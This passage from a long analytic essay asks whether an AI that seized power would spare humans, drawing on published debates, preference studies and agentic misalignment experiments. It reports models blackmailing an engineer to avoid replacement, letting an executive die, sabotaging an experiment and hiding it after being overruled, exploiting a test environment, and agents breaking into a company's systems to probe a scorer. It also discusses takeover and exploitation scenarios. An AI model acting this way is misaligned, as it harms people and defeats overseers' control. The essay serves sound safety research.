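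The sunlight argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training AI systems to be more tenacious because tenacious systems solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. During a test of its hacking skills, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test environment, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This shows that training can produce persistence at a task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want the sun's entire output. Yudkowsky also argues more generally that an AI with a hundred different desires would want all the sunlight it could get if more energy always helped satisfy just one of them.

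Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a fraction of Earth's sunlight, even if the solar system were not large. Soares acknowledges that his case against an indifferent AI does not establish that everyone would die without the further claim that the AI would not care about people at all. Christiano accepts that complete indifference could be fatal but finds it less likely than the other dangers he describes.

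An AI would need some reason to spare humans, even though doing so would require it to give up very little. It might care slightly about people, expect to gain from trading with them, or want to please some other party that cared. Any of these could be enough when a month's delay would reduce what the AI ends up with by only one part in 60 billion. But Christiano notes that preferences this small could also work against humans. An AI would give up equally little by killing people, so a faint dislike of them could be enough to make it do so.

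## Whether an AI that takes over might still care slightly about humans

An AI that cared even slightly about humans might spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Caring slightly means being willing to give up only a tiny share of everything the AI could have, such as a billionth or a trillionth, for humans to survive. Christiano thinks an AI could easily pick up such a preference by accident. Soares and Yudkowsky think this is unlikely, and they doubt that such a weak preference would help people much.

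### Christiano's argument

In his reply beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calculates that a trillionth comes to about $100 a year for humanity as a whole. Most societies would spend far more than that on minor causes, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano calls the relevant cause kindness, by which he means only caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and helping them get what they themselves want. He thinks humans would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to helping such agents. People do kill cows to get something they want, but he doubts they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

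He argues that an AI might be slightly kind because training gives it a mess of separate preferences rather than one clean goal. This is part of what makes AI hard to align with its developers' intentions, but it also means that each preference is another chance to include some kindness. If each preference has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including some concern for people, an AI with a thousand independent preferences would have a 63 percent chance of caring, compared with 0.1 percent for an AI with a single preference. If all thousand came from the same feature of training, they would not be independent, and the chance could fall back to 0.1 percent.

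Humans would also have created the AI, dealt with it constantly, and looked to it like important actors in its world. Christiano sees many ways a mind could come to care a little, for good or ill, about such a civilisation.

Finally, training would do little to remove a tiny amount of kindness. It weakens tendencies that make a system perform worse, but being willing to give up a trillionth of its resources would hardly affect a system's performance. Whether the kindness lasted would depend on quirks of how the AI's mind formed. Christiano can imagine lowering the chance that an AI cares a little to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent sure that an AI would care less than a trillionth, even though humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, care at least a million times more than that.

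One objection is that humans are a biased example. People may have picked out kindness because humans happen to have it, and then mistaken a peculiarity of their own species for a general feature of minds. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill them, whether or not the species was kind. The objection would be much stronger if humans predicted that an AI would like art because humans like art. Even so, a single example is very weak evidence of how common kindness is. It mainly counts against being nearly certain that an AI would have none.

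### Where human kindness came from

Christiano set out much of this case in a comment on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares observes there that a person can think fondly of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that won't make her think fondly of the person. He argues that wanting every kind of mind to flourish is broader than wanting vanilla ice cream, but it is still a human value, and an AI won't adopt it just because it is broad. Soares would be happy with a future that wasn't full of humans if strange artificial minds enjoyed themselves in it, even in ways he could barely understand. He and Yudkowsky repeat the point in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where they call it a great tragedy that AI systems would probably not fulfil such values.

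Soares argues that human kindness evolved because it helped people's ancestors form alliances and win trust, and so have more children. An AI might gain trust in other ways, such as building a reputation for honesty, letting its partners inspect its thinking, or merging with them. Human kindness also involves many specifics, such as how much of another person's aims to adopt, how long to stay patient, and which sorts of cheating to punish. These might differ in a very different mind, and humans might not recognise the result as kindness.

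He also suspects that empathy depends on how the brain works. People may imagine other minds using the same machinery that runs their own, so imagining someone else's pain could easily hurt. An AI might represent people in a form quite unlike its own internal processes, so it could face the same incentives as early humans without developing empathy.

Yudkowsky has a longer list of about ten such accidents, including humans' need to trade favours and their inability to keep exact track of kinship and debts. Christiano thinks the length of the list helps his case. Humans might be an extreme example if kindness had one rare cause, but if ten things each added a little, other minds would probably have some features of their own that produce kindness.

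The dispute therefore depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose human kindness has ten causes, and another kind of mind has an independent 50 percent chance of sharing each one. If any one cause is enough to produce a trace of kindness, about 99.9 percent of such minds will have some, but if all ten are necessary, only about 0.1 percent will. Christiano sees no sign that human kindness needed a special combination of causes. Since the dispute is about traces of kindness, the case where one cause is enough seems closer to the truth.

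He does find one evolutionary argument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were very intelligent, and it has had little time since then to remove kindness that is no longer useful. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so training could remove kindness wherever it got in the way. Christiano answers that this would happen only if kindness made a system do worse in training, and AI systems usually do better when they treat people well. But he agrees that long enough training in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage would eventually eliminate it. A system that spent most of its training outwitting rivals would therefore be less likely to stay kind than one that mostly helped users.

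### Systems that learn from human language

The first AI able to take over may well have started as a language model, trained on an enormous amount of human writing and then trained further to be helpful to people. Nobody will choose it at random from all possible minds. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of slight caring argued that such training makes some kindness considerably more likely, even if developers almost completely fail to give the system the goals they intended. Another pointed out that the orthogonality thesis makes an alien mind probable only if all possible minds are about equally likely.

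Christiano makes a similar comparison with evolution, which produced kindness in humans by accident. Developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and expect the systems at least to appear kind. He sees no good reason why this deliberate pressure should almost never produce any kindness in AI.

But a model can learn about kindness without becoming kind. To predict human writing, it has to understand cruelty as well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that picked up preferences from whatever it read would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven. Something would have to bias it towards the things people speak of fondly. Further training does provide a bias, but developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and a system may behave well for many reasons. Yudkowsky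 and Soares warn that acting nicely 95 percent of the time does not make a system 95 percent nice.

A genuinely kind system might also change as it thought about its own values. Soares imagines an AI that is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. It might resolve this inconsistency by becoming kind to everyone or by giving up kindness. He compares this to a person who greatly enjoys mocking opponents, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops. That person ends up acting on the weaker motive, so an AI could in principle end up acting on a slight kindness. The outcome of such reflection is hard to predict. One reader who accepts that language models show some kindness still gives a 50 percent chance that an AI based on a language model would end up pursuing only its strongest motive.

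An AI's takeover is also evidence about its values. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about humans properly would probably also have prevented a takeover. He puts the chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training at about 1 percent, whereas Greenblatt puts the chance of sufficient kindness at roughly 50 percent or slightly more.

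The reader's argument applies mainly to strong caring. Suppose that out of 100 possible AI systems, 20 care about people so much that they would never seize power, 40 care slightly and 40 don't care at all. A takeover rules out the first 20, but slight caring wouldn't prevent one, so half of the remaining 80 still care slightly. Getting from half to 1 percent also requires believing that slight caring would almost never take a form that protected people.

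### How a weak preference could replace people

In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But if the AI builds an improved imitation of people, he doesn't count that as sparing them. He gave Greenblatt the same answer, saying that an AI's other preferences would probably distort a weak preference about humans, and that keeping existing people alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it.

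Suppose developers train an assistant to satisfy its users, and it ends up valuing expressions of gratitude. While it is weak, only people can thank it, so it helps them and appears kind. After a takeover, it can make other things that thank it. If a person runs on 100 watts and thanks the AI ten times a day, a one-watt program that prints a thank-you every second, or 86,400 a day, would produce more than 800,000 times as many thank-yous per watt.

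The AI would use all the resources it set aside for gratitude to run programs that thank it. If it cared more, and set aside a tenth of its resources instead of a trillionth, it would run more programs and still have no reason to keep anyone alive. A more demanding preference would rule out some substitutes but not others. If the AI wanted thanks only from biological humans, for example, it might breed unusually cheerful ones. People alive at the time would be safe only if the AI valued those particular people and cared whether they found its treatment acceptable.

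Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, they argue, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them. The If Anyone Builds It supplement therefore distinguishes an AI that has all human values but gives them a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might give people a small but good future once it had satisfied its other desires. The second might not, even if it lacked only one human value. For example, an AI with every human value except a desire for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

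Even a promising preference, such as wanting free people to get what they want, could turn out badly for humans. An AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It might keep people apart for their safety and let each of them ruin their own mind. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and don't expect an AI to come even that close to caring about people.

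Christiano objects that kindness doesn't have to be so precise to avoid killing people. Helpers who learn that people hate their plan usually try another one. Respecting someone's wishes also tends to include leaving them some control over their own life. Soares worries more about people who agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But many of those people would still be alive, so his argument casts more doubt on a good future than on survival. Soares partly conceded this during the exchange, saying he had moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He also wasn't sure he would put his confidence in his overall view above 90 percent.

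Human behaviour gives some support to both sides. People have bred dogs to be more obedient and prettier, and might go much further if they could. But one LessWrong reader observed that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them, even with the power of a god. He credits this to a long history in which people who were cared for badly complained and forced others to do better. He expects an AI to have had much less of that correction, and so to care about humans the way humans care about animals or cultures.

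If slightly different values are enough to make a kind agent kill us, we should also be afraid of other humans. Carlsmith sees writers on AI risk moving towards trusting fewer and fewer agents, humans included, to reshape the universe by their own values. One reader of Greenblatt's notes applied the distortion argument to himself and concluded that, after enough reflection, he might most prefer a universe without biological humans. Greenblatt responded by asking whether humans who met aliens living happily on their own planet would really do something as bad to them as killing them. He thinks it reasonably plausible that humans would respect the aliens' wishes.

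### A rule against harming beings who already exist

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks an AI that learned from human culture could well adopt a rule against harming any existing creature with moral standing. This rule would give the AI a reason to leave humans alone, whereas caring about humans would give it a reason to want more of them, or better ones. An AI following the rule would have no wish to create humans if none existed, and it would also spare intelligent octopuses if they had built it.

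This kind of respect avoids the problem with the gratitude programs, because an AI can't respect one person by building a replacement. It also doesn't rank arrangements of matter, so a more powerful AI wouldn't have an ideal human to aim for. The easiest way to respect someone in this sense is to do nothing to them. The commenter adds that an AI with messy, humanlike principles would probably design its successors to respect those principles, even if the successors otherwise pursued their goals relentlessly.

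| What the AI values | A cheap way to satisfy it | What happens to people alive at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of gratitude | Programs that print thanks | It has no reason to keep them alive. |
| The human species | A small breeding population | Nearly all could die. |
| People getting what they want | Granting wishes, under some interpretation of "want" | Many may survive, but their wishes could ruin them. |
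| Not harming existing beings | Leaving them alone | They survive without power. |

In Greenblatt's view, an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who happened to be using some of the matter first. But he thinks people often have other motives. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

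Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that this respect would survive much reflection. He argues that a kind mind might decide it had no special duty to whoever happened to be alive, and that it could do more good for other minds that might exist. He thinks he might reach that conclusion himself. Christiano thinks such strict impartiality is typical of utilitarians but rare in everyone else. He doesn't believe humans would lose 99 percent of their kindness towards existing creatures by thinking for longer.

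A rule about an AI's own actions could also have gaps. People wipe out animal species just by using the land, and an AI might keep its promise never to kill anyone while its factories overheated the planet, so the rule would have to cover side effects. The takeover would also show that any respect the AI had for people was weak, or narrow enough to forbid killing them but not taking away their power. Such a narrow rule would be enough for survival, though, and many human conquerors have followed something like it.

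### From slight caring to a share of resources

Even an AI that preferred a world with humans to one without them might give them nothing. One of Greenblatt's readers compares such an AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the two fruits have the same price, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. The shopper would buy apples only for variety or after growing tired of peaches. Similarly, an AI that valued its ten-billionth galaxy as much as its first might never find that saving humans was the best use of its resources.

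The reader who gave the 1 percent estimate used made-up numbers to show how much even slight care for humans matters. In this example, an AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. It would readily give up the sun to save them, and the reader thought it would also slow its industry down for them.

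An AI willing to give up at most eight million stars for humans would hardly slow down. If it could eventually reach a billion trillion stars, a month's delay would lose it about 17 billion, so it could wait only about twenty minutes. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, whatever they amounted to, would wait about five years. The two might behave alike when both had little to lose, but only the second would give people much time.

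Greenblatt replies that he means the second kind, in which an AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it had to choose. By that definition, an AI that cares slightly would give humans that share, but it is less obvious that training would produce such an AI. His critic thinks this kind of caring fits humans, and minds made up of competing parts that each influence decisions, but not an AI that reinforcement learning has trained to get the highest possible score. The messy mind Christiano describes is closer to the one with competing parts. If a trillionth of those parts were kind and could bargain with the rest, they might secure Earth for humans.

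A slight preference might also not last through a long plan. An AI might choose to preserve Earth if asked for a quick answer, then have many chances to change its mind before it finished expanding. If it had a 99 percent chance of sticking to the choice at each of 500 decisions, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of preserving Earth. It could avoid this by making a binding commitment early, but it would have to care enough to make one.

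### Wishes about humans that would harm them

Training could also give an AI strange or hostile wishes about humans. In Greenblatt's example, an AI that learned to seek approval might rewire people's brains to get it. Christiano mentions that an AI might also dislike people, but doesn't explain how this would arise. Greenblatt guesses that such wishes add an 8 percent chance of many deaths, including a 4 percent chance of extinction, counting drastic alteration without consent as death.

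An AI's wishes could harm humans without being about them. Christiano suggests that an AI might want to turn Earth specifically into a giant data centre. Greenblatt's critic lists aims that sound better but could be just as deadly, such as making the planet beautiful, maximising obedience to the law, or curing cancer by some measure that didn't require living patients. Greenblatt answers that an AI could keep people alive elsewhere, using few resources, while it did what it liked with Earth. That would help if the AI's wish concerned the planet, but not if the AI wanted to do something to the people themselves.

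Greenblatt thinks an AI's wishes about humans are unlikely to cause most of the deaths in a takeover. He expects that an AI that reflected on its values would end up wanting something less specific than a particular state for the people alive today. By the same reasoning, reflection would also weaken a special fondness for those people. A general respect for existing beings might survive reflection better, since it doesn't single out humans.

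An AI that strongly wanted to alter people would refrain only if it also had a strong motive to spare them. Greenblatt estimates perhaps a 30 percent chance that an AI would be motivated to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive. Even that motive might not protect people from being altered if the AI thought they would still be the same people afterward.

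## What experiments on current models show about how they treat humans

Researchers can test how existing models choose when human lives are at stake, although no experiment can reproduce a world that an AI has already taken over. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the team presented each pair in both orders. The team then looked for a set of scores for the outcomes that would explain the answers.

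They assumed that a model's score for an outcome varies around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If x's average is one point higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. Such scores explained larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a loop, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

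To compare lives, the team asked about different numbers of people from different countries. They then fitted a curve to each country's scores, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people. Two groups are worth the same to a model when their curves give the same score. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

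These exchange rates compare some people with others, so they don't measure how much a model would give up to keep humanity alive. An AI could value an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one and still care far more than slightly about both. The shape of the curve may matter more than the exchange rates. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same value, so saving eight billion people instead of four billion adds no more than saving two people instead of one. An AI with that preference might be content to keep a small population. But the team fitted the curve to answers about saving groups of people from illness, so it may not hold for humanity as a whole.

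Larger models tended to give low scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force, although some capable models did not. Larger models were also more averse to having their values changed. A model with both tendencies might dislike seizing power but also resist correction.

### How far the answers depend on wording

*Utility Engineering* gave models no way to say that two groups of people mattered equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o and added a neutral answer. The model chose "No preference" for every pair among the 11 countries. Without the neutral answer, it again ranked some countries above others.

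The original question also left it unclear what would happen to the people in the other option. One reader reran the experiment with the team's code and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives. When he rewrote each option to state both who would be saved and who would die, the ratio fell to 1.7.

He got a more alarming answer from the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which had a 68 percent chance of choosing to receive $30 over saving one person from a terminal illness. In its explanation, the model treated the options as two unrelated pieces of news and seemed not to account for the person dying if it took the money. When the wording made this explicit, it chose to save the person more than 99.9 percent of the time. One of the original researchers replied that he couldn't reproduce the $30 answer. He agreed that the models have no single set of scores that holds in every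 context, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

GPT-4o's apparent selfishness is also doubtful. In the reader's smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life for "you" more than the same years for "you" described as an AI assistant, so it may have been answering as if it were a person.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models a different test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3 percent of these comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent. The test is strict, since one small drop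 anywhere across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results cast doubt on the idea that values become coherent simply because models get larger.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reached the opposite conclusion, that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. They tested 20 models and made each one carry out the tasks it chose. But those preferences concerned things like avoiding tedious work, and a model that is consistent about them might still be inconsistent about lives.

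Few results show how the newest models value human lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to later models and found that only Grok 4 Fast valued people roughly equally across race and sex. That method has the same weaknesses as the original. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures which people, companies and countries they favour, not whose lives they would save.

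The exchange rates are therefore poor evidence that a powerful AI would sacrifice one nation for another, or that it would spare everyone. Changing the wording can shift a ratio from 6.2 to 1.7, so nobody can use this method to tell whether an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for humans or nothing.

### A test in which a person could die

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models could take actions inside a fictional company. In one, a model learns from the company's emails that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Not all of the 16 models did this. Live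 Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* gives a rate of 12 percent for Llama 4.

In a harsher scenario, an executive is trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, which sets off an emergency alert. The model can cancel alerts, a power meant for cases such as drills, and its instructions explicitly forbid misusing it. The executive intends to replace the model, and his plans conflict with the goal it has been given. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alert and let him die.

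Anthropic called the experiment's set-up "extremely contrived" and said it had forced models to choose between failure and harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that harm was the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the tests may have measured problem-solving more than any wish to survive. Some models justified their actions as good for the company, not for themselves. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, went further than the experiment supports when it concluded that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" when their goals or continued existence are at stake.

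In the scenario, saving the executive also meant that the model would lose its goal and be replaced. That resembles the position of a weak AI in the middle of a takeover, when killing people could decide whether it wins. It is much less like the position of an AI that has already won and could spare everyone by delaying its expansion for a month. A model that let the executive die might still have saved him if doing so had meant giving up only a billionth of what it wanted.

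*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two AI agents in a simulation where they ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, which is five out of six, judging by the reported averages. When the prompt called the situation a game, it attacked in one out of six. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two smaller OpenAI models never attacked under either prompt. The potential victims were other AI agents, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would treat people.

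*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) comes closer, because it puts an agent's survival in conflict with avoiding harm to humans, in 570 simulations with 11 models. But its standard instructions give each agent the primary goal of surviving by maintaining its power, so an agent that harmed people might only have been following instructions. None of these experiments tested how a model rules when it has lasting power over a population.

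### How newer models behave

Newer models blackmail much less often in Anthropic's original blackmail test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, with four models and 48 runs in total. The models clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, the length limit cut off some answers, but their reasoning was heading towards refusal. With only three runs for each combination of model, scenario and prompt, the experiment could easily have missed rare blackmail, and the paper recommends testing harder and less public scenarios.

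A perfect score on a well-known test can also mislead. In the technical version of Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations similar to the test. Its rate of misconduct, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like these, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

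Training on examples of good advice worked better. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas, and matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. This improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations because advising a person is so different from deciding whether to blackmail one. It is one of the more encouraging findings on whether training can give a model general concern for people, although Anthropic was testing its own models.

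In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove another AI's ability to report on its own internal states, and its managers overrule it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never hid one in 200 runs. Many of those ten did interfere openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

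In another scenario, a fictional founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back, using a figure that left out $35,000 he had paid himself. In one run, the model helped cheat the investors by sending the notices and later removing the payment from the records. In another run, it also sent the notices, but then found stronger evidence of fraud and disobeyed the founder by warning the investors.

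Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models fail, and tuned this search to some models more than others. The failure rates they report are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use or to which company's model is safest. They also describe a real case in which an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library, to make him change his mind after he rejected its code.

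### Do defiant models calculate, or play a part?

Levin believes that when AI systems defy humans, they have usually taken on a delusional or openly malicious persona. Some of the best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had trained to write insecure code also began making hostile statements about humans, which nobody had trained them to make.

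*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training worsened models' answers to a broad range of questions, but much more on some than on others. A model's internal activity while reading a question before this training partly predicted how well it would answer that question afterward. This fits the idea that such training brings out characters a model has already learned from human writing. Making a hostile statement in a chat is still very different from trying to hurt someone.

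Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for the blackmail. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because it was no longer playing the role Anthropic had trained it to play, though it misbehaved fairly often under its own name too. Training on invented stories about admirable AI systems, together with documents describing the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. But the stories may have worked by teaching ethics rather than by counteracting fiction that portrays AI as a villain.

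Other evidence suggests the behaviour was calculated. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the models that resorted to blackmail "calculated it as the optimal path". Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, its managers would notice and restart it. It then looked for a way to make the run fail while appearing to succeed. Lynch and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but Gemini's sabotage itself took several well-chosen steps.

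The clearest case happened outside a fictional scenario, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt helped to conduct, concluded that their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. About 700 agents joined the attack and divided up the work. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but reasoned their way into joining.

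These agents do not fit Levin's description well. They were wrong about some facts, such as how the scorer would check their work, but they pursued a goal with patience and organisation. They broke into another company's systems because it might help them pass a test, and they did not seem to want to hurt anyone. This is closer to the indifference that Soares and Yudkowsky fear than to malice.

A model that imitates a character can also calculate. It might take its aims from a villain in its training data and then plan carefully to achieve them. So Levin may be partly right about where some defiance comes from, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that defiance is usually irrational.

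Even if only some AI systems behaved as he describes, that would weaken arguments based on how little an AI would lose by sparing people. Those arguments apply only to an AI that weighs gains and losses. Suppose one takeover in ten came from an AI that acted out a hatred of humans regardless of what it would lose, and that these takeovers always ended in extinction. The overall chance of extinction after a takeover would then be at least 10 percent, however little an AI would lose by sparing people. An AI playing a noble character could also disregard its own losses, and protect people when a calculating AI would not.

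Calculating systems may be more common in successful takeovers, and erratic ones in failed attempts. A takeover might require months of planning, secrecy and cooperation, and an AI that became delusional would often reveal what it was doing.

### From tests to a takeover

A model that chooses "A" or "B" doesn't have to act on its choice. Mazeika and colleagues tried to get closer to real behavior by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time, so the scores still failed to predict many answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that changing the wording moved models' answers to a questionnaire about their values by 9.3 percent on average, but their decisions in described scenarios by only 2.5 percent. Those decisions are still only text, but they may be a steadier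 measure than questionnaire answers.

Models may also tell people what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues found that models avoided tasks in which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even when that answer would help. A model with that habit might say that it values human life because people want to hear it, regardless of what it would do with power.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That is no clear sign that suspicion changed its behaviour, but 20 runs are too few to be sure. Recognising a test could distort results in either direction, because a model might behave well when it expects someone to check, or let an executive die when it has worked out that the scenario is fictional. The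 training data of models trained after 2025 may also include descriptions of the blackmail scenario, which makes their good behaviour in it harder to interpret.

Finally, a model's values can change with further training. Training on a modest set of examples made Sonnet 4 behave much better, and narrow training on bad code made other models hostile. A system able to take over would probably have gone through far more training than any model in these experiments, much of it on long tasks where success depends on getting around obstacles. After a takeover, the AI would also decide whether to train its successors to care about people.

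## Whether an AI far stronger than humans would trade with them

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it gained more from their work than it lost by supporting them. Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He grants most of what pessimists assume: the AI gives human welfare no weight, wants more resources and is far stronger than people. He then asks whether robbing them would be its best option.

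### Thompson's four models

In Thompson's running example, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, and people own the zinc.

In his simplest model, people can still punish the AI. If it steals zinc, they can take it back and then fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. S is what the AI gains by stealing without punishment, E is what it gains by buying the zinc, and −P is what it ends up with if people punish it. Thompson assumes that:

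S > E > −P

The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than face punishment. It therefore trades if it believes that people will punish theft. People will do so only if punishing the AI harms them less than tolerating the theft, so an AI might get away with many small thefts.

This model describes a world before a takeover, because people can't punish an AI that holds effectively all power. The other three models assume that punishment no longer works.

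Suppose several equally strong AI systems each dominate one region, and people can move between regions. An AI that takes everything will drive people away, and they will take their ability to produce zinc with them. It could instead skim, which means taking little enough that they stay. S is now what the AI gets by taking everything once, T is what it gets in each period by skimming, and s is the smaller amount it gets in each period after people leave. The AI's discount factor, δ, is the value it places today on one unit that it will receive next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten units next year are worth nine units now. Skimming forever is worth T ÷ (1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ), so skimming is at least as good when:

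δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra amount the AI gets now by taking everything. The left side is how much less it gets later as a result, discounted for the delay.

People are better off leaving only if the rival takes less. Thompson assumes the rival would, perhaps because it is more benevolent or needs less zinc, but Christiano fears that a race between AI systems would kill people. Both could be right at different times, because AI systems would compete to attract people while people helped their industries grow, and would have reason to clear people away once they slowed that growth.

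In the next model, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to keep a territory has a stake in how much its people produce. If the AI takes all the zinc, people have little reason to make more, so it can do better by taxing them and leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. The same inequality applies, with T as the tax and s as what the AI can still take from people who have mostly stopped producing.

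Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because, with backups, it would have no natural lifespan. It might commit itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would be willing to invest. Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term preferences to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that gained power anyway would have less reason to restrain itself.

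Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other AI systems are competing for the same zinc. It has no reason to protect future output, but it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. People can therefore choose to produce only what they need to live on, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson adapts this model from the economist Peter Leeson's research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Suppose the zinc would be worth 10 to the AI if it arrived at once, and the AI could get 8 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least 80 percent as much as zinc delivered now. Otherwise it will leave people alone, and they will stay poor.

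But in this model, the AI can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. It can't clear them off their land or force them to work by threatening to kill them. Thompson discusses slavery separately, arguing that a patient AI would give slaves food, education and healthcare if that made them more productive.

He concludes that three conditions must hold together for the worst outcome:

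- people can't impose credible punishments
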